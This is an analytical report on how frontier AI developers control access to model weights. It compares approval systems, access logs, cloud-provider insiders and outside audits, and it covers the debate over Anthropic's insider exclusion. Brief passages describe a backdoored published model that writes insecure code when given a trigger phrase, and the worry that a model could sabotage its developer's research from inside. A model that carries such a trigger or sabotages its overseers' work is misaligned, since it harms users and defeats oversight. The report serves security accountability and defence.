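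OpenAI's most detailed account is *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, from June 2024. It describes OpenAI's systems at that time, and parts of them may have changed in the more than two years since.

OpenAI staff request access through AccessManager, an internal service that sends each request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Access to storage containing weights requires multi-party approval. Access to sensitive resources expires after a set period unless someone renews it. OpenAI, like Anthropic, didn't publish the length of that period. It also didn't explain whether renewals need the same approvals as the first request. If they don't, a researcher could keep access indefinitely after being approved once.

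AccessManager also addresses roles that are broader than the task requires. A researcher who doesn't know which role gives access to a particular bucket may request a broad one because that is easier. In OpenAI's system, the researcher searches for the resource and an AI model suggests suitable roles. The researcher chooses one, and an approver checks the choice if the policy requires it. This use of AI is fairly safe because the model can only suggest roles. A bad suggestion could still lead to a role that is too broad, particularly if approvers assume the model has already accounted for this.

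Anthropic limited the speed of outgoing data, while OpenAI's research environment blocked traffic to any internet address that wasn't on an approved list. An approved list stops a thief from sending weights straight to their own server. It works less well if the list includes a shared service, such as a code-hosting site, where the thief can open an account. A speed limit would slow that theft too, so the two methods work best together.

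Because research changes quickly, OpenAI considered it vital in some cases to allow exceptions with "compensating controls", which are other measures that make up for the missing one. For example, if a month-long experiment would fail when its access expired, a company might allow longer access but only from one machine, with an alert for every unusual read. This is sensible if someone checks that the other measures exist and removes the exception when the experiment ends. OpenAI didn't say who approves exceptions, how long they last or how many there are.

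In its 2026 job description for the head of its identity and access team, OpenAI also mentions replacing "broad standing privilege". This suggests that some accounts still had broad permanent access when OpenAI wrote the description, or at least that OpenAI expected the new manager to find some. It doesn't show that any of those accounts could read weights, since the 2024 rules could apply fully to weights while staff or programs held permanent access to something else.

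The job description also doesn't show that the situation is improving, since the aim has no deadline. But it is more recent than the 2024 account, and a reminder that a company can run a good approval system for some resources long before it has removed standing privilege from the rest.

### Emergency access, reviews and logs

Both companies have published much more about how staff get access than about the practices that support it:

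| Published account | Kind of claim | Emergency access | Reviews of who has access | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Recommendation to the industry | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "Non-binding" plan | Not covered | Audits of cloud systems, but not specifically of access lists | Central logs; monitoring of access to weights |
| Anthropic's scaling policy 2.2, May 2025 | Commitment to a result | Not covered | Requires plans for security audits | Expects monitoring of access to weights |
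| Anthropic's ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Description | "Exceptions and bypasses", without details | General security audits | Central logs; monitoring of access to weights |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, February and August 2026 | Description, partly redacted | Not among the ten controls | Not among the ten controls | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity |
| Anthropic's Roadmap, October 2026 | Commitment to maintain protections; goals for new ones | No separate goal | No separate goal | Goal of central records by January 2027 |
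| OpenAI, June 2024 | Description | Exceptions with compensating controls | Grants lapse unless renewed | Monitoring exists, but details withheld |

Neither company describes a break-glass account in these documents, although both would need some form of emergency access if their approval systems failed. Anthropic's "bypasses" and OpenAI's exceptions may include one. A company has good reason to keep secret where it stores an emergency credential and who holds it, but it could safely publish how many times staff used emergency access in a year and whether someone reviewed each use.

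Anthropic and OpenAI say little about reviewing access to stored model weights, and neither describes how it does so. But both have agreed to review access by signing the EU code, which calls for an audit at least every six months.

Anthropic has said more about its logs than OpenAI has. It says it stores security records centrally, uses software to look for unusual activity, and makes access to weights a monitoring priority. But it hasn't said whether it records every read of a weight file or only each grant of access. OpenAI deliberately withheld the details of its monitoring, so it's also unclear which of these OpenAI records.

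## What do other frontier developers commit to?

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have published much less than Anthropic and OpenAI about how their staff get access to weights. Most of what they have published is in their frontier safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the developer would then apply. None of the three frameworks limits how long access to weights lasts, caps how many people have it or describes a procedure for emergency access.

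### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists "identity and access management practices" among the ways to prevent theft of weights, but doesn't describe them. It mostly relies on a recommended security level for each dangerous ability, with numbers that follow RAND's scale:

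| What the model can do | Recommended level | Measures on people's access that the level "may include" |
|---|---|---|
| Give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | 2+ | Background checks for staff with sensitive access; an insider-risk team |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | Measures to "prevent unilateral access" |
| Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 | Isolation of the weights |

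Level 2+ is new in this version. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new level because it adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2.

Outsiders can learn from a level roughly which attackers Google DeepMind wants to stop, but little about its controls, because Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals for each level without RAND's concrete measures. Even those measures allow standing access at SL2. The employer in the earlier example could truthfully claim level 2+ while its forty researchers kept all 350,400 of their privilege-hours.

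At SL3, RAND's measures rule out persistent access and let at most 20 people make copies. Google DeepMind could reach its own level 3 without either rule if it judged that other controls would stop the same attackers. This flexibility is defensible because RAND warned that its measures were not a standard, and Google DeepMind expects the best methods to change as research advances. But Google DeepMind lists preventing unilateral access only as one possible measure, when it could have firmly committed to this and still been free to choose the method.

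The levels are also recommendations, so Google DeepMind can accept weaker security for a model if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The reasoning is that thieves will take the easiest copy, so extra security at one company achieves little if a similar model is poorly guarded elsewhere. That may be true of any one company, but if they all reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak security as a reason to keep its own. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them.

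Level 3 could also take effect late, because it applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially. The staff who did that work may have had access to the weights under weaker rules. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches such a point. The warning would have to come early, because a company that still relies on standing access needs time to define narrow roles, choose approvers and set up emergency access.

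### Microsoft's rules for high-risk models

Microsoft rates its most advanced models as low, medium, high or critical risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in February, it promises "robust baseline security protection" for all the models it assesses, and more for those rated high or critical.

Microsoft requires encrypted weights and "access control list hygiene" for high-risk models. Hygiene presumably means access reviews that remove people who no longer need access, but Microsoft doesn't say how often these happen. It also lets only core research, safety and security teams access the weights of its most capable models.

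Limiting access to named teams is less strict than capping the number of people with access, because teams grow. With the same 2% yearly risk per account as before, an intruder's chance of getting into at least one account in a year rises from 33% with 20 people to 98% with 200.

Microsoft says it will probably need tamper-resistant workstations with "enhanced logging" for critical-risk models, as well as physical limits on the speed of connections between the weights and the outside world. It adds that the security methods for such models need more work. Workstation logs would record only what staff did on those machines, so Microsoft would still need a log of file reads to detect an intruder reading the storage bucket from elsewhere.

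Microsoft also cites NIST SP 800-53 and RAND's report as sources of good practice. Neither reference commits Microsoft to much, because NIST lets each organisation choose its controls and Microsoft uses RAND's levels only as a benchmark.

Microsoft updated its framework after new rules in California, New York and the EU, and aligned its scope with them. Anthropic meets California's requirement with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers how it protects weights. California's penalties may have little effect when a commitment is vague, because it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise of "hygiene".

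### What Google and Microsoft do elsewhere

Google's engineers have described much stricter practices than those in Google DeepMind's framework, such as the emergency access rules described by Barrett and colleagues and by Beekley and Bird. But these accounts cover Google's live systems in general and don't mention model weights. Google DeepMind writes that it uses "Google's common security infrastructure", so some of the same rules may well apply to Gemini's weights. However, a training cluster can have different rules from the servers behind Gmail, particularly if researchers need to change their code several times a day. Google could settle this by stating which of its production rules cover weights.

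The evidence for Microsoft is weaker. Microsoft sells a tool for on-request access and gives customers detailed advice on emergency accounts and access reviews, but this doesn't show that its own AI researchers follow the advice. The 38 TB exposure is a reason for doubt, since Microsoft's researchers shared files in a way that the company now advises customers to avoid. The exposure predates the current framework, and Microsoft may have tightened its rules since.

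### Meta's inventory of weights

In version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on 7 April 2026, Meta promises "heightened access controls to model weights" once a model reaches the "high" or "critical" risk threshold, but doesn't explain what the controls are.

Meta's commitment is weaker for its more dangerous models. At the critical threshold, it commits to preventing theft and tampering only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it doesn't make at the high threshold. Meta may be admitting that nobody can guarantee protection against the attackers a critical model would attract, but "commercially practicable" also lets it reject a control because it costs too much.

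Meta argues that the security a critical model needs, including strict limits on who can reach the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because many staff have to work with the model. It would therefore continue development only after reducing the risk. This is a strong argument against limiting access to a handful of people, but a weaker one against granting access on request. In the earlier example, all forty researchers could still work with the weights after the company removed 99.5% of their privilege-hours.

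Meta has said more about what it already does. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 28 April 2026, describes the security around its first Muse model:

- **Inventory.** Meta keeps a central list of where its weights are, and looks for copies that nobody has registered.
- **Sensitivity scores.** Each checkpoint gets a score, and those with higher scores get stronger controls.
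- **Access controls.** Meta limits access to the weights and controls both reading and writing.
- **Monitoring.** A central team watches continuously for signs of unauthorised access, tampering or theft.

Meta's inventory should help with forgotten checkpoints and backups, which access rules on the main bucket can't protect. It resembles the register of devices and locations in the EU code, which Meta refused to sign. The scores are also sensible, since a late checkpoint of a capable model needs more protection than an early one. The access controls are harder to judge because Meta doesn't mention how many people have access, any time limit, or whether access needs approval. Its description would fit a company that gave 500 people permanent access.

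Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk before it added safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. That rating should have triggered the heightened access controls in the framework, but the report's security section doesn't mention them. Meta may apply them through the sensitivity scores, but outsiders can't tell what changed when the model crossed the threshold.

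Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) refers back to the same measures and adds none. By then, Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. Meta has promised an overview of weight security in every such report, but repeating an old one doesn't show whether the controls have kept up with the model.

### When a developer publishes the weights

Meta also publishes the weights of some of its models. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). There is no point in limiting who can read Meta's own copy of a model's weights once anyone can download them.

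Before an open release, keeping a model's weights secret matters as much as it does for a closed model. When Meta tests a model it may publish, it accounts for people who could train the model further, since anyone who downloads the weights can do so. Depending on the results, Meta might delay the release or keep the model closed, but it loses that choice if someone leaks the weights first.

Other files remain worth stealing after the release. A checkpoint saved shortly before the published version would give a thief almost nothing new, but the developer may also hold:

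- a more capable model that it has decided to keep closed;
- the next version, which is still in training;
- a version that it never trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Meta made a "helpful-only" variant of Muse Spark 1.1, which skipped refusal training, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. As long as the main model is closed, this variant is one of the most dangerous files the company could lose, because a thief would get the model's full abilities with no refusals to remove. If Meta published the main model's weights, losing the variant would matter less, since anyone could remove the main model's refusals with a little further training.

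Publishing weights also makes write access more important. Suppose an intruder can't read anything secret but can write to the bucket from which a developer publishes its models. The intruder could replace a model with one that behaves normally in most conversations but writes insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Everyone who then downloaded it would get the altered version. The developer could publish a corrected file, but couldn't replace the copies people had already downloaded.

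A common defence is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that is calculated from the file and changes if the file changes. Users can calculate the hash of their own copy and compare it with the published one. This catches a file that someone swapped on a download site, but not weights that an intruder altered before the developer calculated the hash, because the two hashes will then match.

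The developer should calculate the hash of the exact file it tested, store it where the people who manage the release bucket can't change it, and have a second person check the release file against it on release day. Staff should need a grant to write to the release bucket, even if anyone can read from it. The log of writes is also more useful than the log of reads, which would mostly record ordinary downloads.

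One company's release can also affect how well another guards its weights. Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security level for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. If Meta publishes a model that matches one of Google's, Google could decide that its own needs less protection. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing a model similar to one that is free to download. But two models can be equally good at biology while one is far better at hacking, so Google would have to compare them on every dangerous ability before lowering the level.

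### The published commitments side by side

In the table below, "in place" means a company says it already uses the practice, whether or not an outsider has checked. "Goal" covers plans, as well as measures that a company would apply only to more dangerous models. A control marked "not mentioned" may still exist, since a company may not write about every control it has.

| Developer and documents | No standing human access | Automatic expiry | Second approver | Emergency access described | Periodic access reviews | Access logs |
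|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (plans and reports, 2023–2026) | Goal | In place | In place | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | In place, but may not cover every read |
| OpenAI (account of June 2024; job description of 2026) | Goal | In place in 2024 | In place in 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned (monitoring only) |
| Google DeepMind (framework 3.1, April 2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Goal: a possible measure at level 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
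| Microsoft (framework, February 2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Goal: "hygiene" for high-risk models | Goal: workstations for critical-risk models |
| Meta (framework 2, April 2026; model reports, April and July 2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned (monitoring only) |
| Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral, NVIDIA, xAI | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

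The last row is not evidence against those five companies. Amazon, the chip maker NVIDIA and Elon Musk's company xAI have published frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Those grades cover overall safety, so they are weak evidence about how the three companies control access to weights.

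The table also understates some companies' commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all promised periodic access reviews by signing the EU code or its security chapter, even where their own documents don't mention these reviews.

The gap between the first two rows and the next three is partly due to the type of document. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate accounts of their security, while Google DeepMind and Microsoft gave it a few paragraphs in a framework that is mostly about dangerous abilities. Google may well have better access controls than Anthropic or OpenAI, given how long it has been building them for its other systems, but people who have to rely on public statements have much less to hold it to.

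Companies also have security reasons for saying little. Microsoft writes that it is "judicious about sharing sensitive safety- and security-relevant information" to avoid accidentally increasing risk. Meta withholds details of its safeguards against misuse because publishing the details would weaken them, but it gives no separate reason for its brief account of weight security.

This is a good reason to withhold some details, such as who approves requests, but a poor reason to withhold whether access expires or needs a second person's approval, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed. An intruder who took over an employee's account would discover those rules the first time they tried to open the weights.

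## Do the commitments cover insiders and cloud providers, and can outsiders check them?

Anthropic has said which attackers its protections are meant to stop. In May 2025 it excluded employees who can ask for access to the weights, and people disagree about whether it also excluded staff at the cloud companies that run its models.

### The employees Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Until then, the only insider threats it had explicitly excluded from its ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded every "sophisticated insider", whether or not a state had compromised them. It uses that term for anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access.

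"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access, not their skill. A researcher who knows nothing about hacking qualifies if they are on the eligibility list. At a company that uses on-request access, the people on that list are therefore the ones the standard doesn't commit the company to stopping. If the forty researchers in the earlier example move from standing to on-request access, all forty remain excluded. If the list grows to eighty, the excluded group doubles even though the policy hasn't changed.

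Anthropic did promise "robust controls" against basic insiders, who can't request access to systems that process model weights. Read literally, that group includes an identity administrator who lacks this access but may be able to give an account permission to read the weights. The promise would then cover that administrator but not a junior researcher on the access list.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision and gave a reason for each type of dangerous ability that the standard addresses:

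- **Help with weapons.** The danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards in general, is more likely to cause that than theft. Anthropic thought the few employees capable of theft made no significant difference.
- **Automated AI research.** Anthropic was mainly worried that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

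Anthropic still checks the excluded employees through two-party control, which applies to the people who request access, but it doesn't promise that this will be enough. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders.

### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. He pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained what counts as a system that processes weights or how many employees can access one. If the phrase covers everyone who works with weights except through a tightly restricted interface, it could include a large share of the technical staff.

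He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees and still be "highly protected" against organised criminals, who remained in scope. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If each of the forty eligible accounts has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, there is a 55% chance that at least one will be. Anthropic has promised to stop these criminals, so it needs controls that work even when someone misuses an eligible account.

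Those controls would also stop some dishonest employees, but not all. A rule that only approved laptops may sign in keeps out a thief in another country but not an employee, who already has the laptop, can touch the hardware key and knows which reasons an approver will accept. The exclusion therefore leaves a gap, though a smaller one than it first appears.

Greenblatt rejected both of Anthropic's reasons. Greenblatt argued that a model stolen for its commercial value could then spread to people who want weapons, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The second objection seems stronger, because the reason it addresses covers only what the model might do inside Anthropic.

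The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. He acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, and thought most other companies had worse policies. He also pointed out that staff often judge security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. Once the standard excludes theft by staff, finding a way to do it no longer shows that the company has broken its promise.

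### What version 3 promises about insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 and dropped that version's list of which attackers were in or out of scope. Anthropic instead promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It never claimed that those protections would stop a sophisticated insider, so the new policy still doesn't commit it to stopping one.

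Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still includes this promise. Both versions also contain a much stricter standard for insiders that would apply once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. A developer should then be able to show that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive.

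However, this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own plan for that stage relies on the central records described earlier, which might help catch a thief but don't stop anyone from reading a file.

Under version 3.0, the recommendation is stronger in two situations, and Anthropic decides whether either has arisen. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety along these lines or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make a strong case, Anthropic will match them.

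### Habryka's argument about cloud providers

The dispute over cloud providers began in November 2025, when version 2.2 was still in force. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Weights are only as safe as the data centres where they run.
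2. Anthropic promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams".
3. Staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not Anthropic's insiders, so the insider exclusion doesn't apply to them. They also don't fit its exclusion for about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack.
4. Customers can use Claude in many of these companies' cloud regions, so the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
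5. With a senior executive's support, a team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to a server and alter the records of who had been there.
6. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing. He didn't find its choice especially reckless, and he didn't think such a theft was likely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year.

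Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere Anthropic deploys its models, including clouds. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that the May 2025 change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level.

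### Which steps are in dispute?

Nobody in the discussion denied that Claude's weights run in other companies' data centres or that the policy named corporate espionage teams. The first argument was about step 3, specifically the meaning of "insider". Karnofsky thought the word naturally included people at partner companies. Habryka reported that the five to fifteen people he had asked read it the way he did.

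The two readings exclude very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 7% with 75 people and 92% with 2,500. Karnofsky replied that more of the people who fit the definition would be inside Anthropic than outside it, but neither he nor Clinton gave a figure.

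Karnofsky later said he took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to access to *systems* instead. On his reading, a partner's employee who can physically reach a server but has no authorised access to the weights is in scope, which is close to what Habryka had argued. Anthropic also required itself to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard, which fits better with securing partners' environments than with excluding partners from the standard's scope as insiders.

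The remaining steps, 5 and 6, are about engineering. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic is highly protected against such people, but said he didn't know all the details. Another commenter pointed to AWS's Nitro servers, which don't let even the most privileged AWS staff reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

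Habryka replied that hardware attacks by people with physical access to the machine have a long history. He also cited an Anthropic paper on protecting models while they run, and wrote that most of the measures it recommends are not standard practice in data centres.

Habryka is probably right that a skilled team free to take apart an ordinary server could extract its secrets. But his conclusion also requires that Anthropic's partners take no extra precautions to protect Claude, and he had no direct evidence of that. Anthropic published no evidence that they take any. The public record therefore supports neither the "probably" in his title nor an assurance that there is no problem.

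In Version 3, Anthropic no longer explicitly promises protection against corporate espionage teams, which makes it harder to ask whether it has breached its policy. Karnofsky had said he would push for a clearer text, but he had also come to think the policy was too detailed. Under the new recommendations, developers that all follow a credible safety regime could stop treating each other as threats to their weights. This could one day take Google and Microsoft off Anthropic's list of threats, since both develop their own models as well as hosting Claude.

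OpenAI faces the same problem if it still runs its research on Microsoft's cloud. For Google DeepMind, the cloud provider's staff are colleagues.

### Controls on the provider's staff

Cloud providers give customers some control over whether the provider's employees can see their data. With Google Cloud's Access Approval or Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a support engineer who needs to see a customer's data must first get the customer's permission. This is multi-party approval across two companies, and it works well against a dishonest engineer acting alone. Both products make exceptions for some emergencies and legal demands.

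Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs record what Google's staff did with a customer's data and why. The audit logs described earlier mostly cover the customer's own people and programs, so an investigator needs both. A developer could feed these entries into the program that matches reads to grants, and have it raise an alarm if a provider's employee accesses the weights bucket without a support case.

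However, the provider runs the approval system and writes the log. An executive who can order staff to bypass the approval system can probably also have them bypass the log. Someone who opens a server and attaches equipment to it bypasses both.

A developer can also keep its master key outside the provider's systems, so that the provider's storage staff can't decrypt the stored weights. The server still needs the data key when it loads the model. Encrypted computing, the hardware-conditioned key release described earlier, protects the weights at that point, but the developer has to trust the chip's designer more.

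| Who wants the weights | Provider-side approval | Provider access logs | Encrypted computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A support engineer acting alone | Usually stops them | Record the access | Usually stops them |
| An administrator of the provider's servers | May not, if they can avoid the support tools | Record only what passes through logged tools | Usually stops them |
| A team with an executive's support and physical access | Little help | Little help | Makes theft harder, but may not stop it |
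| The developer's own employee, with a valid grant | No help | No help | Little help if the approved software lets them read the weights |

None of these measures fully answers step 6 of Habryka's argument. Encrypted computing comes closest and would be the most useful measure for a developer to confirm publicly. A developer could state what share of its inference servers use it without revealing the servers' locations.

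### What outside checks cover

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* is 186 pages long but doesn't include the number of people who can request the weights, so outsiders have to rely on someone with access to more information. Several kinds of check already exist, but most examine something else.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on controls that the company itself has described. For the more demanding version, Type 2, the firm tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, usually by checking samples. Anthropic listed SOC 2 as external validation for its basic ASL-2 standard and expected audits for ASL-3 to use sampling too.

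Sampling catches common failures but often misses rare ones. Suppose five of the forty researchers' 480 yearly grants bypassed approval. An auditor who picks 25 grants at random has about a 76% chance of missing all five. Checking grants also reveals nothing about an account with standing access, because its owner never has to request a grant. The auditor should instead start from the full list of accounts that can read the bucket or change its rules.

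ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that a company has a system for identifying risks and choosing controls, within a scope that the company defines. If the scope covers the customer-facing service but not the research cluster, the certificate provides no information about who can read a new checkpoint. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would follow an approach "aligned with" this standard, which is a weaker claim than holding a certificate that covers the weights.

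Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, address the question more directly. The same plan included outside testers who would simulate attacks by insiders. A developer could give the testers an eligible researcher's account and laptop and ask them to take a decoy file from the weights bucket. This can reveal a route for the company to close, but other routes may exist even if the testers fail. The test also doesn't show how many people have access.

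METR's reviews concerned misalignment and did not test who can reach the weights. METR first reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic (2025) on the danger that Claude Opus 4 might act against the company's interests, and later reviewed the August 2026 report, as described earlier.

Anthropic's current policy allows for a broader review. Under version 3.0, an outside reviewer would receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. That reviewer could presumably read the hidden caveats on six of the ten weight controls and judge whether Anthropic had good reason to hide them. Anthropic must arrange this review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request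 such a review earlier. Reviewers must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities, but the policy doesn't require experience in computer security.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. If these evaluators are allowed to query the identity system and read the access logs, they could check who has access to the weights, which the other reviewers can't do. If they only test models, they will learn no more about that access than METR did.

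| Check | Does it test who can reach the weights? |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Partly, by sampling, if the systems that hold weights are in scope |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Only indirectly, and only within the scope the company chose |
| Penetration test | Tests whether the testers can reach them, not who else can |
| METR's reviews | No |
| Yearly outside review of Anthropic's policy | No; it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked |
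| Embedded evaluators | Possibly, depending on what they may inspect |

Anthropic's employees can check some things that outsiders can't. Under version 3.0 of the policy, staff with regular clearance receive the full Risk Reports and can report breaches anonymously. For example, an engineer who reads that every request needs a second employee's approval can report a team that skips this step. Outsiders sometimes notice problems too. According to The Next Web, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors who were misusing a key to its models. But outsiders are less likely to notice if someone secretly copies a weight file.

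### Numbers a developer could publish

A developer could answer most of the open questions with a few totals, published once or twice a year:

- how many people can request access to the weights, including people at cloud providers and other partners;
- how many people and programs have standing access;
- how many people can change the rules for the bucket, the key or the identity system;
- how many grants the company issued, how many requests it refused, and the longest grant it allows;
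- how many times staff used emergency access outside drills, and how many of those uses someone else reviewed;
- how many access reviews are overdue, and by how long;
- how many exceptions are open, and the age of the oldest.

These totals would help outsiders far more than attackers. An intruder who learns that 60 people can request access still doesn't know who they are, and professional networking sites already make it easy to guess. The last two items are more sensitive, because a long backlog suggests that an old account might still work. The company could publish those six months late or as ranges.

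A company could report "20 people with access" but define access in a way that excludes everyone who can grant it, or everyone employed by a partner. Habryka and Karnofsky argued over this ambiguity. An auditor should therefore agree on the definitions first and then take the counts directly from the access systems, since the company's own list may omit accounts it has forgotten.
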